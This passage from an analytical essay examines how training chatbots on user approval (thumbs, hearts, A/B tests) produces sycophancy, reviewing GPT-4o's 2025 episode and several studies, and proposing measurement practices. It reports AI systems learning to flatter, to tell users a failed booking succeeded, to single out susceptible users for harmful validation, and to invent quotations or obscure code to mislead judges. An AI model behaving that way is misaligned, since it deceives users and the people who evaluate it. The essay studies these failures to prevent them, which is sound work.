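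The accounts also differ on the cause. The reporters say teams that examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation is simpler than OpenAI's but compatible with it, since weighting liked exchanges heavily would weaken the primary signal.

People in the A/B test liked HH, but its release brought immediate ridicule. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the assistant replied that the idea "has potential". The reactions may have differed partly because the loudest critics weren't typical users. Another reason is probably that a person rates one answer at a time. A woman who reads that her café plan is brilliant has no way of knowing that the assistant praises nearly every plan. People discovered this by comparing answers on social media, which participants in an A/B test have little occasion to do.

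The rollback didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the current version already flatters people, an A/B test against it measures only the additional flattery, so a series of small changes can each pass the test and add up to a large one.

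### Training on users' choices between answers

GPT-4o's training used other user feedback besides thumbs. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their own questions and used their choices to train updates to the model.

Such choices are clearer evidence than thumbs of what people prefer, but no better as evidence of what helps them. Two answers that differ only slightly will often contain the same facts, so users can choose only by manner. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs the content is equivalent and users pick the warmer answer 60% of the time. In the other 20, one answer is more accurate, and users pick it 70% of the time. The data then contain 48 votes for the warmer answer and 14 for the more accurate one, even though users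 prefer accuracy more strongly when the answers differ in it. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs can learn both preferences, but it has four times as many examples of the preference for warmth.

OpenAI had a strong business reason to keep using user feedback. In December 2025, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that Altman had told staff in a "code red" memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback from users, rather than professional evaluations. They write that an internal shift towards such feedback had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also significantly raised the number of daily users. A person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. According to the article, Altman believed that the company had dealt with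 the worst effects and could now benefit from the approach.

His position is defensible. A thumbs down usually does mean something went wrong, and professional raters don't know what a particular user needed. But the increase in daily users can't show that the worst effects are gone, because the flattering version also did well on that measure.

Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that the same memo said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. This public leaderboard ranks models by which of two answers to the same prompt people choose. A company that aims for first place there has another reason to train on the answers people prefer in quick comparisons.

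### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It had first tried to do so in August 2025, but restored the model for paying subscribers after users protested. In 2026 the company gave declining use as its reason. The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that company officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. The allegations in these lawsuits do not establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

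GPT-4o's popularity still influenced the models that followed. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also let users set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. Such a setting is safer than rewarding warmth when training a model for everyone, because people who want blunt answers don't get flattery that others voted for.

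OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Instant on especially difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios reports that the new model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in them than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI used the feedback to choose the conversations but judged the answers on accuracy, so an assistant can't do well on such a test by being charming.

By October 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Outside researchers also found improvements. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possibly delusional beliefs. The renewed interest in user signals evidently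 didn't bring GPT-4o's behaviour back in full. We can't tell from these results how much weight OpenAI now gives to thumbs and choices in training, since it could have increased that weight while strengthening other signals to compensate.

### Choosing a version is also optimisation

A company could remove all thumb and heart ratings from training and still end up with an assistant shaped by approval. If it tests several versions on users and keeps the one with the most approval or return visits, it is selecting for whatever raises those measures. It is just choosing between whole versions instead of single answers.

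Suppose a company makes five candidate versions of its assistant that vary at random in usefulness and flattery. They vary equally in each, and both qualities increase return visits equally. If the company releases the candidate with the most return visits, that candidate will on average be 0.82 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and flattery. If the company does this for five updates, each time making variations on the previous winner, flattery ends up about four standard deviations higher than at the start, even though nobody trained for it or measured it.

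The split between usefulness and flattery depends on how much the candidates vary in each. If they vary only half as much in usefulness as in flattery, four-fifths of the gain in return visits will come from flattery. OpenAI's process may have had this effect because it had already kept only the versions with the best intelligence and safety scores. That probably left the finalists more alike in ability than in manner, so the A/B test would have selected mostly on manner.

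Selection of this kind is much weaker than training. Meta's training run picked the best of four answers over a million times, while an A/B test of five versions picks once. But selection can use measures that are hard to train on. Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard to model as a reward because it is distant from any single answer. A company can still compare return visits between two finished versions, so A/B tests are probably the main way retention shapes an assistant.

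The reward model for hearts can have the same effect without an A/B test. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block any version that would get fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. If a company does this for every release, it will tend to block versions that give honest but unwelcome answers, even if they weren't trained on hearts.

### Experiments with simulated users

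Researchers had warned about training on thumbs before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told of the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with any political view and to support plans that would harm the user. The original safety-trained model rarely did such things, and the change took only a few rounds of training.

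Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful validation, and gave the assistant background information that hinted at which users these were. The most worrying result was that even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to treat them badly while behaving properly with everyone else. An example with invented approval rates shows why training rewards this behavior.

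| | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 50% | 60% | 59.8% |
| Validation for everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Validation for susceptible users only | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Giving every user validation would sharply lower average approval, but giving it only to targeted users raises the average by 0.8 points. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones. In the study, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Adding safety examples to the training improved scores on such tests without removing much of the bad behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

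These experiments show what training on thumbs can produce, but they give little evidence of how often it happens. The background descriptions made susceptible users much easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary chats. Thumbs were also the main reward, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine several reward signals. Meta's test on real users found nothing so severe, but its published results are averages and a breakdown by type of conversation, which would not reveal harm to one user in fifty.

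Simulated users also behave differently from people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that human users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. With people, the sycophancy of user and model tended to escalate together, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. A study with simulated users could therefore miss escalating sycophancy between a real person and an assistant, or exaggerate how readily people reward flattery.

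When an assistant can't tell users apart, theory predicts that training on preferences optimises for an average over the different types of user, according to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026). Everybody would then get somewhat more validation, as in the earlier example where 20 enthusiastic raters set the tone for 100 people. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training a model to be warmer makes it more likely to agree with false claims in emotional contexts. This matters for Meta's result because the extra hearts came with a warmer tone and were concentrated in emotional conversations.

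In a more recent experiment, feedback misled models with hardly any flattery of users. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small models work on tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. One type of judge was a separate model that read only the simulated user's request and reaction. In online shopping tasks, an early version of this judge mistook polite resignation for success, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. A better version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models that learned from this version stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work.

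The better judge couldn't help in customer-service tasks, because customers saw the conversation but not whether the system had done what they asked. It classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

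## Testing whether people approve of answers that serve them badly

In Kongsilp's experiment, language models played the customers who thanked a failing assistant. Real people also approve of answers that serve them badly, but how often depends on what researchers have compared their approval with: whether the answer was true, whether people later regretted acting on it, or how they felt after a month of use. An assistant can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

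### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in the journal Science in March, first measured how often 11 widely used models side with the person asking. They tried three kinds of text:

| Text | Humans siding with the person | Models siding with the person |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 everyday requests for advice | 39% | 48% more than humans |
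| 2,000 posts whose writers a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 descriptions of possibly harmful acts, such as forging a signature | No comparison | 47% |

The paper labels each model by its difference from the 39% baseline, so the 48% is probably in percentage points. That would mean the models took the person's side in about 87% of the answers that took a clear position. The second row has a zero because the researchers picked only posts with that verdict. Any model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would therefore look lenient by comparison, but siding with half of these people is still a lot.

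The researchers then ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a quarrel where the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either backed them or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were with the affirming model, on scales from 1 to 7.

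| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People preferred the model that left them less willing to make amends. In an exploratory check of messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI significantly changed people's judgments of the quarrel. Changing only the tone of a sycophantic assistant would therefore probably leave this effect in place.

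The evidence that the affirming answers served people badly is clearest for the imagined quarrels, where a crowd of outsiders had already found the person at fault. Nobody checked who was right in the real quarrels. A woman whose flatmate really had mistreated her may have been right not to apologise. The study also had no neutral condition, so it can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but people often took them as agreement.

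The ratings also differed less than the headline result suggests. People's likelihood of returning rose by 0.61 points, or 13%, which implies an average of about 4.7 out of 7 for the model that told them they were wrong. Most of these people liked honest criticism somewhat less but didn't reject it. A reward model trained on many such ratings would still learn to score the affirming answer higher.

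### Thumbs on real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic co-authors, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts. The models checked whether a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, replace their values with the assistant's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In Anthropic's example, someone going through a rough patch asks whether her partner is being manipulative. The assistant might confirm her suspicion without question, tell her to put protecting herself first, or draft a confrontational message that she sends unchanged.

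Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Counting moderate cases too, problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking about her marriage.

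These are rates of *potential* harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did next. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the person had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the person had acted out of line with their own values. Both figures probably miss many cases, since people don't always return to the same chat to describe what happened. The classifiers can also flag harm that isn't there. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. Because these problems are so rare, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would inflate the figures a lot.

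To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
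| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment that wasn't their own | Much lower |

The classifiers recognised people who had acted on bad advice largely by their expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", so we can't conclude from the last two rows that people withdraw their approval once they act on such advice. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that the assistant wrote, and 100 come back to the chat to say they wish they hadn't. Those 100 will dominate the group with signs of having acted, and they will give few thumbs up. Most of the other 900 won't be counted, though some may be delighted with how it went.

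The contrast between the rows still shows that people mark an answer down when they notice it has hurt them, whereas people who come to believe something false usually don't notice, so their ratings stay high. Waiting a week before asking for a rating might catch bad advice about a text message, but it would help much less with a belief in a conspiracy.

Each thumbs up or down in this data applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better answer. Someone in distress may have pressed thumbs up because the assistant was kind, and might have done the same if it had also disagreed with her. But the researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so the higher ratings don't come only from comparing personal conversations with technical ones.

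They also tested how a professional reward model rates such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgment, sampled 32 answers to each, and let a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Giving the model more answers to choose from barely changed the share of disempowering answers among its picks. Training on these broader criteria apparently removed the preference for such answers that thumbs-up ratings alone would produce, but it didn't teach the model to avoid them.

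### A month of conversations

Cheng's participants had one conversation and Sharma's data covered single chats, so neither study shows whether people keep liking what they liked at first. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, they gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later.

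The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity while it writes, to control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, confide and express feelings, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. They randomly assigned people to one of five strengths from −1 to +1. They also randomised whether people talked about personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

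| Outcome, on scales from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | about +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | about +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm chatbots became less engaging with each session, while the cold ones became more engaging. Sadness at ending the conversations rose in every group, and faster with the warm chatbots, even as people felt less understood over time. In this sense, people came to want the warm chatbots more while enjoying them less. A company that compared the versions after one session would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm one by the end of the month.

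They diverged only partly, however. People still found the warm versions more engaging after 20 sessions. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have closed after about 11 more sessions, but nobody tested that. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. Every conversation was scheduled, so the trial measured what people said they wanted, not whether they chose to come back.

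Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the paper describes as a sign of dependency forming. That figure means little by itself, because a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were pure noise, equally likely to go up or down. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. It suggests that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters.

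None of this made people measurably better or worse off. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health (a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being) was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out a benefit as large as the 0.09 that people gained from four weeks off Facebook. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed a benefit over the month rather than been harmed.

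*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users fared worst. The researchers collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people and tracked loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation topic, but they didn't assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the finding about heavy users is a correlation.

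The randomised comparisons gave a less clear answer. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) called the effects of voice "highly nuanced", because they depended on people's emotional state at the start and on how long they used it. The paper also analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. An average over the trial's 981 participants could easily miss effects on such a small group. The trial is also only indirect evidence about approval, since its main outcomes were people's well-being and habits, not their ratings of the answers.

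### Wrong answers that persuade

The most direct test is to compare people's judgments with the correct answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained small models against reward models, then asked people to judge the results. In one task, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid people more for judging correctly.

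| | Story questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Change in answers that people accepted as correct | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in answers that were correct | Almost none | Almost none |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in wrong answers that people accepted | +23.5 points | +18.3 points |

The story model learned to invent quotations and build consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

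For a time this was the standard demonstration that ordinary training on human approval teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the setup had made it nearly impossible for the model to succeed honestly. The training software cut each story off so early that in about 87% of cases the model had too little of it to answer. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

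They reran the story task with a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the full text. Training on approval made the model more truthful, raising accuracy from 49%, which is what guessing would give, to 72%.

This removes much of the original evidence but doesn't prove the opposite. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups, left out the human judges, and changed several things at once. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text wasn't the whole explanation. In programming, the software had cut off only about a third of the problems, and they thought the cuts could explain part of the result. They don't doubt the general risk, and note that training on user feedback has caused such behaviour in real products.

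Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as a realistic picture of a judge who lacks the time to check, so the dispute is partly about which situation the experiment resembles. A user who asks about her own lab results is much like the reward model that wasn't given the story, because she can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. A programmer who runs the code is closer to the corrected version. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on approval makes a model more accurate when the judge has the evidence and the model can find the right answer, and that it rewards persuasion when neither is true.

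### Votes between models

The reward model in the story task learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard later renamed LM Arena. Visitors to the site compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site scores each model with the rule for paired comparisons given earlier. Voters favoured longer answers and, to a lesser degree, answers with headings, lists and bold type, so a developer could raise a model's ranking without making it more capable.

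In 2024 the site's operators published a correction. They added the style differences between the two answers to the formula, so that for length it becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c × d))

Here a and b are the models' scores, d is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and c is the advantage that length gives. The fit estimates c and the scores together from all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, with answers of 400 words against 200, and suppose c is 0.9. Then d is 200/600, or 0.33, and length contributes 0.9 × 0.33, or 0.3, to A's total lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The remaining 0.11 comes from everything else, so with answers of equal length, A would win about 53% of votes.

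The correction moved small models with long, tidy answers, such as GPT-4o mini, down the ranking and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up. The operators later made the corrected ranking the default.

The correction can account only for features that someone has thought to count. Headings are easy to count, but praise and a confident tone are not. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on the site. The public version ranked 32nd when the site tested it. The correction can also go too far. Some long answers are better because they include more, such as a step that the short one left out, and the formula treats part of that advantage as style.

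### When approval is a good guide

These studies looked for failures, so they give a gloomier picture than ordinary use would. The Arena's operators also asked experts to check the facts and judge a sample of the same contests. Ordinary voters agreed with the experts in 72 to 83% of cases, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (79 to 90%). However, the contests set a strong model against much weaker ones, so many were probably easy to judge. Agreement would likely be lower if both answers were good and one contained a subtle error.

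Negative ratings seem especially trustworthy. Someone who presses thumbs down has usually run into a real fault, such as code that crashes or a refusal that makes no sense, and the users in Sharma's data who regretted acting on advice rated those conversations poorly. OpenAI built a difficult accuracy test from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. But a lack of complaints about medical explanations, for example, may mean either that the explanations are good or that users couldn't spot the faults.

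People also like flattery only up to a point. Many users mocked the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as soon as they compared its answers. In Kirk's trial the moderately warm chatbot did best, and people liked the warmest one less. They rated warm and cold chatbots as equally helpful throughout the month, so a developer who asks "How helpful was this?" may get a more reliable answer than one who counts heart reactions. Cheng's results are a reason for caution, because people in that study also rated the flattering replies higher on quality. The results probably differ because Cheng's models changed what they told users about the users' own conduct, while Kirk's mainly changed how they said things.

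Approval looks most reliable when people can check an answer and have no personal stake in it. It is least reliable when people ask about themselves, and developers also have the fewest other ways to check those answers. If a company reports one approval rate for its whole product, that rate will mostly reflect the questions where approval is a reliable measure.

### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users signed petitions and campaigned under the slogan "keep4o". Many described the model as a friend or partner, and others said it was better for their writing. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. By then only paying customers could choose it, so the share among them was higher, at about 1.2% if one user in twelve pays.

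There is a good case that these people were expressing a considered preference. They had been able to compare GPT-4o with its successors for six months, they were paying for it, they knew that critics called it sycophantic, and they gave reasons. That involves far more reflection than giving a thumbs up. They were also asking for continued access, whereas most people in the experiment on time limits chose to restrict their own use of social media.

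The evidence for attachment comes mainly from Kirk's trial. After one month of short conversations, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once. Some of them had been talking to a deliberately cold model about government policy. People can evidently become sad at losing a chatbot without having measurably benefited from it, so the strength of the protest isn't evidence that GPT-4o was good for the protesters.

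People can be attached to something and still endorse that attachment on reflection, as most do with their friends. A better test of a preference is whether someone would still choose the model after being told plainly what it does, including that it praises most plans it sees. Some of GPT-4o's users would surely still have chosen it. A novelist who wants encouragement to finish a draft, for example, may know exactly what she is getting. Someone who relied on it to confirm her belief that her family was plotting against her would probably have chosen it too, but her choice should count for much less.

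I think the protests deserve weight as evidence of what the protesters wanted, but they are poor evidence about everyone else. The protesters had stayed with the model to the end, and users it had harmed or bored had less reason to join them. OpenAI could have learned more by asking the same people again two months later. If some still missed using it for their writing, that would have been strong evidence of a considered preference. If others had stopped thinking about it, that would have been harder to interpret, because people also get used to losing things that were good for them.

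## Setting up measurement and training for lasting satisfaction

A developer can routinely ask people twice before a launch, without waiting for a protest. To do that well, the team has to decide what it will use the answers for, whom to ask, when to ask them, and how many replies it needs. An outside reviewer can ask the company to explain each of these decisions.

### Decide what each signal is for

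A team can use thumbs-down ratings to find faults, to decide whether to ship a new version, or to train the model, and each use is riskier than the one before. If a user marks down a correct answer because she didn't like hearing it, an engineer looking for faults will read the conversation and move on. A release rule based on ratings would count hers against the whole version, and training on it would teach the assistant to avoid such answers with everyone.

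The team should write down how it will use the data before collecting any, and keep at least one measure of satisfaction out of both training and launch decisions. Han and colleagues propose using one reward model for hearts both to train Meta's chatbot and to check new releases. But training the chatbot to win hearts also helps it pass a test that predicts hearts, so the team would learn little from the check. A delayed survey that nobody trains on would work better. If hearts rise after training and the survey answers don't improve, the assistant has probably learned something that earns hearts without helping people.

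### Ask a random sample, then ask again

The team should pick conversations at random, whether or not the user pressed a feedback button, and include those that ended after one message. It can ask at the end whether the person got what she came for, then follow up once she has had time to try the advice. That might be the same evening for a spreadsheet formula and two weeks later for a difficult talk with her boss. A good follow-up question is "Knowing how it went, would you want the same kind of answer again?" Someone who got accurate but unwelcome advice can say yes even if she wouldn't call herself satisfied.

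People like to be consistent, so their answer to the first question may influence their answer to the later one. The team can measure this by asking a random half of the sample only the later question. It should also contact people who have stopped using the product, and correct for non-response as the video platforms do.

The analysis has to cover everyone in the sample, including people who never acted on the advice. Suppose a persuasive assistant gets 600 of 1,000 people to act, a cautious one gets 300 of 1,000, and 20% of those who act in each group regret it. The persuasive assistant leaves twice as many people with regrets (120 versus 60), but also twice as many glad they acted. A team that compares only the regret rates among people who acted will miss both differences.

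If immediate ratings rise and later ratings fall, the assistant is getting better at sounding helpful. When response rates differ between the two arms of an A/B test, the people who answer in each arm may no longer be comparable.

### Let raters see the consequences

Waiting for real consequences is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate them. Their argument is that an immediate rating reflects what a person expects to happen, and the advice itself has shaped that expectation:

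- Immediate rating: the value she expects, given what she now believes
- Hindsight rating: the value she can expect, given a model of the world that the conversation hasn't influenced

An assistant can raise a user's immediate rating by making her more optimistic, even if her situation doesn't improve, but it can raise her hindsight rating only by leading her to a better decision.

In the main experiment, a shop's chatbot has the price and features of three products, and a simulated customer can learn the features only by asking. A larger language model plays the customer, who has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one product or none. In the hindsight version, the customer learns whether the purchase met the requirement, then compares the chatbot's service with another. Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons, and trained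 others on comparisons made before the customer learned the outcome.

They also scored each decision objectively. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scores 0.8.

When the researchers trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction climbed steadily while the average score fell below zero, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the researchers trained on hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the score rose.

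The researchers then gave ten shopping scenarios to 200 real people, half of whom used each kind of chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item | 64% | 23% |

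The gap of 0.05 in the first row has a standard error of about 0.14, so a team that ran an ordinary A/B test on satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the honest chatbot. The table also suggests that honesty needn't reduce immediate approval by much. People's first ratings correlated significantly with how good their purchases were when the chatbot was trained on hindsight, but not when it was trained on immediate feedback. Training on hindsight may therefore keep first ratings, which are easy to collect, useful for finding faults.

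Shopping suits this method unusually well because a simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but not whether a street needs another café. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's errors give the assistant no incentive to deceive, as long as the simulator never sees the conversation. That seems right, but a simulator that overestimates how many cafés succeed would still train the assistant to encourage people to open them. In the human study, people who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't give a chatbot a lower rating for talking them out of a good purchase.

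Hindsight training seems to reduce flattery only slightly. On TrustLLM's sycophancy tests, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight. On questions that test for made-up facts, where higher is better, hindsight training raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50. The method probably reduces false claims more than excessive praise.

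A developer who uses simulated consequences should regularly compare them with what real users report in the delayed survey. If the two stop agreeing for some kind of question, the simulator is no longer safe to use for training on that kind. The simulator should also produce several outcomes for each answer, because a single unlucky outcome would otherwise penalise good advice.

### Work out the sample size first

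Before starting an A/B test, the team should decide the smallest change it cares about and calculate how many observations it needs. For a signal that is either present or absent, with a usual rate of p, the number in each arm is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / (change in p)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. The first part comes to 15.7, which the rule of thumb rounds to 16.

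| Change to detect | Calculation | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Hearts rise by 5%, from 1 to 1.05 per 1,000 answers | 15.7 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.00005² | 6.3 million answers |
| The same, with 20 correlated answers from each user | 6.3 million × 2.9 | 18 million answers from 910,000 users |
| Satisfied users rise from 60% to 61% | 15.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² | 38,000 replies |
| Flattering answers to test prompts rise from 5% to 7% | 15.7 × 0.0563 / 0.02² | 2,200 answers |

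In the last row, 0.0563 is the average of p(1 − p) at the two rates. The 2.9 in the second row adjusts for some people giving hearts freely and others never giving them. If each user contributes m answers whose signals have a correlation of r, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1) × r times as large. With 20 answers and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so twenty answers from one person give about as much information as seven from different people.

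This matters for Meta's published result. With a million prompts in each arm, a rise had to be at least about 12.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the factor of 2.9 applied there, the interval for the moderate version's 9.7% rise would run from about −6% to +25%, so the rise could be chance. The aggressive version's 28% rise would still be clearly above zero, with an interval of 12% to 44%. The real factor depends on how many prompts each person sent and how alike their reactions were, and Han and colleagues report neither.

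Delayed surveys need even larger samples. If a tenth of people answer the first question and a tenth of those answer the second, the team must sample 3.8 million conversations per arm to get 38,000 complete replies. Most teams would have to settle for detecting a three-point change, which takes about 4,200 replies from 420,000 conversations.

A common mistake is to check the results daily and stop at the first significant one, which produces far more than 5% false alarms.

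### Report each type of use separately

A single average can hide harm to a small group, as in this invented survey.

| Type of use | Share of replies | Satisfied, old version | Satisfied, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 70% | 72% |
| Other practical questions | 45% | 60% | 61% |
| Companionship and personal advice | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 65.1% | 66.0% |

The overall figure rises by almost a point while satisfaction with personal conversations falls sharply. The opposite can happen with hearts, which rose most in emotional conversations when Meta's chatbot became warmer. A team that saw only the total number of hearts could mistake a change in companionship for a better product.

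To detect a three-point fall in the personal group, the team needs about 4,100 replies from that group in each arm. If the group gives only 5% of all replies, that would take 82,000 replies per arm, so it makes sense to survey these users more often and give each of their replies less weight in the overall average. With ten types of use, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant change by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If one type looks worse, the team can delay the release and repeat the test on new users.

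Analysts should sort conversations by the user's first message, not by the whole exchange. Otherwise, a new version that turns practical questions into friendly chats will change how those conversations are classified, and comparisons within each type will no longer be between similar conversations. If the shares of each type differ between randomly assigned groups, the sorting has gone wrong.

### Limit what approval can do in training

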